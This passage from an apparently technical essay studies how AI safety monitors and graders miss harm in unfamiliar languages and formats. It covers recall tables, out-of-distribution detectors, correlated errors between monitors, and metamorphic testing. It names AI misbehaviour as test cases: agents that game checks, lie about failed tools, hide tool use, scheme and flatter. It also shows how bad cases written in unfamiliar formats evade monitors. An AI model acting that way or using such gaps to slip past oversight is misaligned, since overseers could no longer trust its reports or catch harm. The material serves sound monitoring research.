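| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, given the rule | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| BabelGuard-7B, given the rule | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% |

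The first four guards did not receive the rules, some of which concern how companies develop and deploy AI rather than harmful content. Their recall is low partly because they were not built for this task. Zhao and colleagues trained BabelGuard themselves, and its training covered most of the same rules.

BabelGuard's scores hardly vary by language. On disguised violations, its F1 ranges from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese, with English at 0.92. The type of text affects this guard far more than the language does. Its overall F1 falls from 0.97 on open violations to 0.66 on responses. However, all 13 settings use widely written languages such as German, Arabic and Japanese, and Zhao and colleagues do not break down the other guards' scores by language.

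Stating the rule in the prompt is an easy fix when a guard doesn't know the rule, but it won't help a guard that cannot read the text. For rules that BabelGuard had not seen in training, adding the rule to the prompt raised its recall on disguised violations from 56% to 72% and cut false alarms from 6% to 4%.

The low recall on responses may also reflect debatable labels. Zhao and colleagues kept only cases where at least four of five language models agreed, but individual human annotators agreed with the resulting labels 73% of the time for responses, compared with 88% for open violations.

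### Detecting conversations unlike the training data

A conversation in plain English can also be unfamiliar to a monitor if it contains a kind of failure that the monitor's training left out. Existing guards have trained on so much safety data that such failures are hard to find. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure to use as tests. In one example, an assistant tries to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list, receives an error and tells the user that it succeeded. In the training data, such calls to outside tools always worked and the conversations were labelled safe.

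They then added out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much a conversation differs from the training data rather than how harmful it is. One detector uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. For a conversation of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Feng and colleagues trained the model to predict safe conversations, so an unusual conversation should have a higher perplexity.

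The other detector uses the guard's activations. From the safe training conversations, it calculates the average activations μ and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation with activations h is

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ))

For a single activation, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an activation of 16 has a distance of 3. With many activations, the distance also depends on how unusual their combination is. If two activations normally rise together, a conversation in which one is high and the other low will have a large distance even if neither value is unusual by itself.

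The combined score adds the detector's score to the guard's:

S = S(guard) + λ × S(detector)

Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight λ that did not lower recall on familiar kinds of harm. They set each threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations scored above it. The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B. "Jailbreaks" are prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request, and "scheming" means that the assistant mentions being tested in its reasoning and plans for a harmful outcome later.

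| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
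| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes familiar harm, and on the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, using both detectors raised recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. Adding detectors can therefore improve monitoring with less compute than a larger guard needs, but the Gemma monitor still missed about three-fifths of the unfamiliar failures with both detectors.

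With both detectors, the monitor flagged lies about tools and insecure code less than 1% of the time, which was less often than it flagged ordinary safe conversations. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity works badly when only a few tokens are unusual, because the rest dilute them. For example, if 95 tokens in a conversation have a probability of one half and the other five have a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is still only 2.7.

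Feng and colleagues trained a guard on six of the excluded kinds and tested it on the seventh. The guard became much better at detecting hidden tool use and scheming, but for most kinds the variety itself added little. Taking the highest score from five guards did not help, because the guards tended to make the same mistakes.

### False alarms on Swahili

A detector of unusual text may flag a language because it is rare in the training data. To measure this, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding a detector based on perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding one based on Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%, which would make the system nearly unusable for Swahili speakers. Setting the threshold in the usual way does not reveal this problem, because it limits false alarms only on familiar conversations.

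Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector cut the rate to 7.6% and left average recall on the English tests unchanged. This fix is practical for languages a developer has thought of, but 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%.

The guard classified every safe Swahili conversation correctly, but a guard that understood nothing and called every Swahili conversation safe would have the same record. The benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the guard can read Swahili or whether the 20 added examples made harmful Swahili harder to detect.

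### Suspicions that a monitor does not state

Some models got a number comparison wrong even though their activations contained the right answer. A monitor's activations may likewise contain evidence of harm that its verdict leaves out. A July 2026 experiment tested for such evidence in three open monitors: a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion. The monitors read records of coding agents, some of which had cheated. For example, an agent might write the two strings that an automatic check searched for instead of making the requested change.

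The researchers translated the monitors' activations into English with a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes the activations and a second reconstructs them from the description. The models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, which does not guarantee that the description is true.

Descriptions from evenly spaced points in the records were mostly about the text at that point, such as a list of commands. They were nearly identical for one agent that cheated and another that solved the same task honestly. Descriptions taken as the monitor answered "Did the agent reward-hack?" were more useful. A simple classifier trained on them detected cheating better than the monitor's own verdict did, except on one dataset where the agents' original reasoning was still visible.

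A classifier trained on the monitor's chain of thought recovered more of the missed cheating than one trained on the translated activations, although the activations revealed a few cases that the chain of thought did not. A probe applied directly to the activations did best overall, but it gives only a score, which reviewers can't check the way they can check written reasoning.

These comparisons probably overstate how much information the monitors had but left out of their verdicts, because the classifiers and the probe were trained on labelled examples of cheating and the monitors were not. The same objection applied to the probes that compared numbers. Comparing the classifiers' verdicts with those of monitors trained on the labelled records would show how much of the difference remains.

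## What a format gap does to an estimate of reliability

A developer who tests a monitor on a mixed sample of bad cases gets a single figure for its recall, which depends on the mix of formats as well as on the monitor. If s is the share of bad cases in unfamiliar formats, a is recall in familiar formats and b is recall in unfamiliar ones, overall recall is

R = (1 − s)a + sb

Suppose one hypothetical monitor has 95% recall in familiar formats and 40% in unfamiliar ones, while another has 94% and 89%. When 2% of bad cases are in unfamiliar formats, both monitors have an overall recall of 93.9%. If that share rises to 30%, the first monitor's overall recall falls to 78.5% and the second's to 92.5%, although neither monitor has changed.

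An operator could easily overlook such a rise, because s is a share of the bad cases, not of all text. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, a switch to an unfamiliar format in 28 of those 100 raises s from 2% to 30% but changes less than 0.03% of the traffic.

Average recall is the right figure for predicting how many bad cases will get through, as long as the mix of formats stays the same. If the mix may change, recall in the worst format is safer, since no mix can push overall recall below it. It is also the relevant figure for people who always write in that format.

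### When only the missed cases remain

The monitor itself can change the mix of formats. Suppose 980 of 1,000 bad cases are in familiar formats and 20 are in unfamiliar ones. The first monitor misses 49 of the 980 and 12 of the 20, so unfamiliar formats make up 2% of the bad cases but 20% of the misses. The table shows what happens if each new round of bad cases has the same mix as the previous round's misses.

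| Round | Share in unfamiliar formats | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 93.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 84.2% |
| 3 | 75% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 97% | 41.5% |

Each round multiplies the odds that a remaining bad case is in an unfamiliar format by 12, because the miss rate is 60% for unfamiliar formats and 5% for familiar ones.

This calculation assumes that whoever produces the bad cases drops the formats that fail and repeats the ones that succeed, and that recall within each format stays the same. The shift would be slower if they could not tell what the monitor had caught, or if the surviving cases in familiar formats were the hard ones, because the monitor would then miss more cases in those formats too. Training a model against a grader can produce similar selection, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging several graders does not remove an error they all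 share.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose the operator adds a second monitor with the same recall and acts when either one flags a case. Each monitor misses 60% of the bad cases in unfamiliar formats. If their errors are independent, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of those cases get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second monitor catches nothing new and the combined miss rate stays at 60%.

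A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, covers the cases in between. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between the two monitors' errors, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 60%, the joint miss rate is 36% plus ρ times 24%, where ρ is the correlation between the misses. A negative correlation could lower the joint rate to 20% but no further, because two groups that each contain 60% of the cases must share at least 20% of all cases.

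A test on the usual mix of formats would barely show whether the second monitor helps with unfamiliar ones. The table gives overall recall, assuming that errors in familiar formats are independent.

| | 2% unfamiliar | 30% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 93.9% | 78.5% |
| Two monitors, independent misses in unfamiliar formats | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Two monitors, identical misses in unfamiliar formats | 98.6% | 81.8% |

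### Measuring shared errors

Software engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and compare the outputs, hoping that the teams' errors will be independent. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986 found that such versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the same in programs written by twelve language models. Combining three versions gave 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

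Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement they would expect from independent models with the same accuracy. Take two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 1%, and on a third of those they would choose the same wrong option. The expected agreement is therefore 81.3%. The measure is

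κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agree on 90.7% of the questions, κ is about 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.

Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models grade free-text answers without a reference answer. These judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After accounting for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5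 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models that were both accurate.

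### Shared errors or difficult questions?

The 33% figure assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options, which is often untrue. If a multiple-choice question asked for 75 + 48 in base 9, most models that got it wrong would choose 123, the base-10 sum, so two models with nothing else in common could make the same mistake.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed both leaderboards with this in mind. (Garg is also an author of the earlier study.) They estimated the probability that model j handles item i correctly as

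Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total to a probability. Each answer option counted as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option could have its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

That result does not show that the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement also vanished, because the method treated any question that all of them failed as hard. The excess reappeared as they added models from other developers. On the larger leaderboard, some structure remained that matched the models' developers rather than the questions' topics. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern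 of agreement.

A format gap shows why the distinction matters less to an operator than to a researcher. Suppose the errors of the two monitors above are independent within each format. Each monitor misses 6.1% of all bad cases at the original mix, so if their errors were also independent overall, both would miss 0.4% of bad cases. Instead, both miss 1.0%, because their misses are concentrated in the unfamiliar formats. Adjusting for differences in difficulty between formats would remove the whole excess, but the same cases would still get past both monitors.

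The remedy depends on why the monitors fail. If two monitors fail because the format is hard for every model, replacing one with another developer's model will help only if that model reads the format better.

### Different developers and larger panels

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps catch false claims. They gave 15 open models true and false claims, and used probes on the models' activations to classify each claim. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, that share was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

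Their formula shows why the effect is small. For two monitors that each miss 60% of cases, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 44.6% to 42.2%. Lowering each monitor's miss rate to 50% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces joint misses to 34%. An operator should therefore look first for a monitor that is accurate in the unfamiliar format, and only then for one from a different family.

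Model family is also a crude guide to how differently two models behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared models' answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how much better two answers compress together than separately. Models whose texts shared less structure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models selected for sharing less structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

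Adding many judges brings diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically. The effective number of independent votes among k judges with an average error correlation of φ is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge's was 71.8%.

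Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items that divided them. However, grouping items by how much people disagreed explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of judge made correlated errors. Possible causes included shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria and unstated marking conventions, but the data could not separate them.

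A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, estimates that its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel did better than any one of them. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

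Agreement between models is most informative when their wrong answers differ from one another. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, under those conditions, agreement can identify correct reasoning better than reward models trained to check each step. Agreement would be much less informative about base-9 sums if the wrong answers clustered on 123.

Majority voting is also a bad rule for monitors that miss most cases. Nine independent monitors with 40% recall would catch only 27% of bad cases by majority vote. Acting on any single flag would catch 99%, but if each monitor had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the group would flag 37% of harmless cases.

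In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models.

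### Do models share errors in unfamiliar formats?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary English questions or popular programming languages. No study cited here measures how often two monitors miss the same harmful text in an unfamiliar notation, so the true figure in the example could be anywhere from 36% to 60%, or lower.

Models show signs of sharing errors about rare scripts. Reddy and colleagues found that several models mistook Osmanya for Osage. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked models from four developers 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172. The questions tested knowledge about scripts rather than the ability to read them. Over two-fifths of the shared errors were about whether a script had a religious use, which can be a matter of definition.

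Errors can also be nearly independent. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies, 14 models did little better than chance in Amharic, and the average correlation between models in which items they got right was only 0.05. Independence that comes from guessing is of little use. Two monitors that each flag half of all cases at random would together miss only 25% of the bad ones, but they would also flag 75% of the harmless ones.

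Together, these results suggest that models' errors are more likely to coincide when a format tends to produce one particular mistake, as base 9 does, than when models can only guess.

A test's format can also hide questions that every model would otherwise get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model was right on every question. Without them, every model got the same ten questions wrong, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Part of this difference comes from guessing. If 50 models chose independently at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million.

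### How much does a rare format matter?

The strongest reason not to worry about a format gap is that the format may be very rare. In the training text that Reddy and colleagues sampled, the six rarest of their 20 unfamiliar scripts together supplied less than 0.003% of the digits. If bad cases used scripts in the same proportions, a 55-point gap in those six would lower overall recall by less than two thousandths of a point. But the Perso-Arabic script alone supplied 12%, so a script that is unfamiliar to a model is not always rare. Counts of training text are also a poor guide to which formats people will choose if they want to avoid a monitor.

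Accuracy in familiar formats gives some indication of accuracy in other formats. Wu and colleagues found that models that did better under the default rules usually did better under changed ones, and in Chen's test the best model score fell from 91% to 77%, about as much as the average fell. Accuracy in familiar formats can therefore help an operator choose between monitors, but it doesn't show how large the chosen monitor's gap is. It can also be very misleading, since two coding agents with nearly equal scores in Python were 88 points apart in esoteric languages.

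A more practical answer is to send unfamiliar formats to human reviewers. Suppose a filter recognises 90% of the bad cases in unfamiliar formats, whether or not the monitor flags them, and reviewers judge all of those correctly. Recall in unfamiliar formats then rises from 40% to 94%, and overall recall stays at 94.7% even when 30% of bad cases are in those formats. Selection for unfamiliar formats nearly stops, because the miss rate is 6% in those formats and 5% in familiar ones. After three rounds, the unfamiliar share would be 3.4% instead of 97%.

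How much reviewers would have to read depends on how much harmless text is in those formats. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations used them, and the filter recognised the formats as well in harmless conversations as in harmful ones, reviewers would have to read about 900 conversations, nearly all harmless. They would also need to understand the formats.

A format that uses its own characters is easy to recognise. For example, a short program can detect Tamil digits from their character codes. Detectors of unusual text cover more formats but can raise many false alarms, as they did on Swahili. A sum in base 9 may contain only ordinary digits, and a program in which plus and minus swap meanings looks like any other program, so a filter would have to detect the sentence that changes the rule.

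## How to test a grader or monitor for format gaps

A developer can measure a format gap by giving a grader the same cases in two formats and comparing its verdicts case by case. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) traces to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. The tester makes a known change to an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. For example, shuffling a list should not change what a sorting program returns, and a tester can check this without knowing the sorted order.

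*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language software in a method called CheckList. Its three kinds of test also suit graders. A minimum functionality test is an easy question with a known answer, such as whether 75 + 48 is 113. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as rewriting the sum in Tamil digits, and checks that the verdict stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding an error to a correct solution, and checks that the score does not rise. Invariance and directional tests do not require known answers. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one place name for another in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial sentiment classifier changed its verdict in 20.8% of the tests.

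A test for a format gap could go as follows:

1. Collect at least 200 cases with known right verdicts, about half of which the grader should accept. Check that no simple rule, such as accepting the longer answers, scores well.
2. Write a program that puts each case, including the answer to be graded, into the unfamiliar format and changes nothing else.
3. Convert each rewritten case back with a separately written program and compare it with the original. If the cases are computer programs, run both versions on the same inputs.
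4. Give the grader each version twice, in separate conversations, with the instructions and settings it will have in use.
5. Record refusals, cut-off responses and unreadable verdicts separately from wrong verdicts.
6. Compare the verdicts case by case, counting accepted wrong answers separately from rejected right ones.

### Checking that the two versions are equivalent

Programs are better than models at rewriting the test cases, because models often fail to make the requested change. Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5 design and write tests for five graders, which scored qualities such as toxicity and faithfulness to a source. In 29% of the tests where the planned change suited the grader, a panel of GPT-5.2 verdicts did not confirm that the text made the change.

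They also check whether the planned change affects the quality being graded. Layout has no bearing on whether a summary is faithful, but it does affect whether a letter looks professional. A lower professionalism score after the paragraph breaks are removed may therefore be correct.

A program can confirm that a layout change left every word and number in place, and Golsefid relied on such a check. For paraphrases, Golsefid used language models to check that the meaning was unchanged. That is reasonable in ordinary English, but a model that checks a Tamil translation may have the same gap as the grader, so translations need checking by people who read both languages. Model checks can also fail for other reasons. Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded the models' unanimous verdict that their reworded instructions were equivalent, because the models had consulted the code that generated the instructions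 instead of judging the instructions themselves.

### Repeats and controls

A grader can change its verdict on an identical prompt, so some differences between formats are noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) borrows two checks from laboratory measurement to deal with this. The first, a null test, compares two runs of the same thing and should find no difference. For a grader, this means comparing two runs in the familiar format. Suppose that 4 of 200 verdicts are right only in the first run and 5 only in the second. Noise then changes about 9 verdicts between runs, although accuracy differs by only half a percentage point.

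The second check is to make a deliberate change of known size, or "known dose", that the test should detect. Kaplan, for example, trained models on medical advice and chose what share of it was harmful. A developer testing a grader could make a fifth of the cases unreadable. If the grader normally gets 90% right and gets 50% of the unreadable cases right by guessing, its accuracy should fall to 82%. If the test doesn't detect that drop, it would also miss a format gap of the same size.

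A grader's test results can depend on whether it reasons before answering. One model in Kaplan's study seemed unaffected by training data that was three-quarters harmful, as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who might later switch off a monitor's reasoning to save money should test it with reasoning on and off.

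Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it rates the same model before and after a change, provided those biases stay the same. But a bias that appears only in Tamil does not cancel out in a comparison between English and Tamil. The known verdicts in a format test should therefore come from people, programs, or a judge already validated in both formats.

### Comparing the verdicts in pairs

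Suppose a grader judges 200 cases in ordinary digits and again in Tamil digits, with these results.

| | Right in Tamil digits | Wrong in Tamil digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right in ordinary digits | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong in ordinary digits | 10 | 10 |

The grader is right 90% of the time in ordinary digits and 80% in Tamil digits, a gap of 10 points. The 160 cases on which it did equally well in both formats do not affect the gap. If the format made no difference on average, each of the other 40 would be equally likely to favour either format, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. If b cases are right only in the familiar format and c only in the unfamiliar one, the statistic is

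(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

The p-value is about 0.002, so a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand tests if there were no gap. The standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where n is the number of cases. Here that is 3.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 16 points.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions of the test. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities instead of using an approximation, but it is too conservative. Its false-alarm rate averaged about 2% when the limit was 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend either the formula above or the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.0022 to 0.0015.

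McNemar's test can miss a format effect that helps some cases and hurts others. If 20 verdicts were right only in ordinary digits and 20 only in Tamil digits, the accuracy gap and the test statistic would both be zero. But the format would have changed 40 verdicts, compared with 9 for a repeat run. Someone who relies on individual verdicts should also look at how many changed.

Small gaps require large samples. If changing the format switches a fifth of the cases between right and wrong, about 160 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, while a 5-point gap takes about 630. A study with too few cases can't show that there is no gap. In 36 of the 87 combinations of judge and task that Bellibatlu and colleagues interpreted, the measured effect was smaller than the smallest effect the data could reliably detect, and they call those results uninformative.

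Rewriting one case in six ways does not produce six independent cases, because a hard case tends to be hard in every version. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated items.

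Testing many formats also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 formats and no real gaps, on average one test will give a p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Tamil result above would still be significant if it were one of 20 tests.

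### When the test finds no misses

A monitor that flags all 300 harmful messages in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have a 5% chance of flagging all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). More generally, after n cases with no misses, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 3/n (the rule of three).

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the same rule to drug trials that observed no side effects, and also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a monitor, the equivalent is to ask whether the people who labelled the messages could read the format well enough to recognise harm.

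Only bad cases in the format in question count towards n. If 6 of the 300 harmful messages were in Tamil, a perfect score would still allow a miss rate of up to 39% in Tamil. (The figure comes from solving (1 − m)⁶ = 0.05 for the miss rate m, because the rule of three is inaccurate for small samples.)

Small samples also limit the test of four judges in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The software changes a response's spacing, wording or length, or reverses its meaning, and then checks the judge's verdict. On two of the three benchmarks with layout tests, changes to blank lines, spaces and indentation produced the lowest average scores. But most tests used ten source items per benchmark, and a judge that passed all ten could still fail up to 26% of the time.

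### Finding the step that fails

The paired test shows that a grader has a gap but not why. To find the cause, the developer can ask the grader a series of questions about the same case, each testing one step. The table shows these questions for a sum in Tamil digits, ௭௫ + ௪௮, with the proposed answer ௧௧௩. In ordinary digits, this is 75 + 48 = 113, which is wrong because it leaves out the carry.

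| Step | Question | Right response | Repair to try if this step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the format | What script are these digits in? | Tamil | Name the script and list its digits in the prompt |
| Translate | What are ௭௫ and ௪௮ in ordinary digits? | 75 and 48 | List the digits, or convert them with a program |
| Solve | What is ௭௫ + ௪௮? | 123, in either script | Allow reasoning, give worked examples or provide a calculator |
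| Grade | Is ௧௧௩ the right answer? | No | Supply a reference answer that a person or program has checked |
| Report | How correct is ௧௧௩, from 0 to 10? | A low score | Use yes or no, or set the cutoff on labelled cases |

The developer should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the translation from one step doesn't help with the next. They should also ask every question in ordinary digits, because a grader that can't add in any script doesn't have a format gap. In the grading step, the grader should see the right answer, ௧௨௩, as often as the wrong one. The wrong answer's last digit is correct, so the grader can't find the mistake by checking only the right-hand column.

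Suppose a grader is tested on 200 cases with sums in Tamil digits. It names the script correctly 98% of the time and translates the numbers correctly 96% of the time, but it solves only 60% of the sums and grades only 62% of the answers correctly. With ordinary digits, it gets each task right at least 95% of the time. The grader can read Tamil digits but has trouble calculating with them, so the first fix to try is having it write the sum in ordinary digits before grading. If it solved 95% of the Tamil sums but still graded only 62% of the answers correctly, reading and arithmetic would not be the problem, and giving it a checked reference answer would be a better first fix to try.

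These diagnoses are guesses until the developer repeats the paired test with the repair in place. A grader can fail at an early step and still succeed at a later one, for example by correctly rejecting an answer to a problem it could not solve. If listing the digits closes the gap, the grader lacked that information, but if the gap stays the same, the problem probably lies elsewhere.

For a changed rule such as base 9, the comprehension check replaces naming the script. A monitor reading Swahili might be asked to name the language, translate the message, state what the sender wants, decide whether the reply is harmful and give a score. If it translates the message perfectly but labels it harmless, it may need a clearer rule rather than more training in Swahili.

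### Testing without known answers

When nobody can supply the right verdicts, for example because the work is too advanced for the available experts, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for contradictions in the model's answers. Each of their rules specifies how the true answers must be related when the inputs are related in a certain way. If the model's answers break a rule, at least one of them must be wrong, although the check doesn't identify which.

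They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should not change. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.5. Even an amateur could see that at least one of the two ratings was wrong in these cases, though no person could have said which was right.

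The same method works on a grader that accepts or rejects answers. If its verdicts on two equivalent versions differ, exactly one of them is wrong. So if the verdicts differ on 12% of cases, the grader's error rates in the two formats add up to at least 12%, and at least one of those rates is 6% or higher.

A grader that gives the same verdict on both versions of an item can still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake on both. Consistency checks can reveal errors that nobody could otherwise find, but passing them is weak evidence of accuracy.

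Researchers now generate such checks in large numbers. *LGMT* (2026) uses the rules of formal logic to rewrite reasoning problems in 20 ways, such as changing the symbols or restating a premise. The six models tested often gave contradictory answers, especially when a rewrite changed the symbols or the conclusion. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys similar tests of reasoning steps, generated code and answers about software bugs.

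Checks designed for a particular grader may be more informative than general ones. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges of faithfulness by their pass rate on tailored tests, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels. With the general tests from *Judge Reliability Harness*, the correlation was 0.10. The comparison covers only faithfulness, and part of the difference may come from the number of valid cases, which was 55 in the general set and 165 in the tailored one.

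### Choosing which formats to test

No list of formats can be complete. Ribeiro and colleagues say the same of their list of language skills, which they offer as a starting point for testers to extend. A developer can start with the formats that appear in the system's traffic, then group others by how common they are in public text and sample from each group. For numeral scripts, this could mean drawing five from each of four groups, from the most common to the rarest. Sampling in proportion to use would nearly always pick the common ones.

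The rule of three also applies to formats. If a developer tests 20 randomly chosen rare scripts and finds no gaps, up to 14% of rare scripts could still have one. This assumes that each test was large enough to detect a gap. Rarity is only a rough guide to difficulty, as the results for number punctuation showed.

A program can also generate new notations. There are more than 3.6 million ways to reassign the ten digits, so that 7 might stand for 2 and 2 for 9. A model is unlikely to have been trained on any particular one, and the prompt can include the full key. Comparing results for reassigned digits with results for ten unfamiliar symbols would show how much the digits' usual meanings interfere, as in the earlier comparison of swapped and new operators in code.

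Automated search can find harmful formats faster than random sampling. Sclar and colleagues' FormatSpread procedure generates equivalent layouts from a handwritten grammar of interchangeable parts, such as separators and numbering styles. Trying every layout on every question would take too many model runs, so the procedure uses half its runs to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst.

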